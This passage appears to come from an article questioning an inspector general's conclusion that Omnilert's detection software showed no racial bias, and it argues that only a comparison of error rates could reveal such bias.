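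An independent investigator also needs technical skill. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert's software "did not show any bias" because it looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race. That reasoning is weak, because software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with darker skin or in certain lighting, and only a comparison of error rates would reveal the difference. Allen's grandfather also wondered whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which testing the software can't show.
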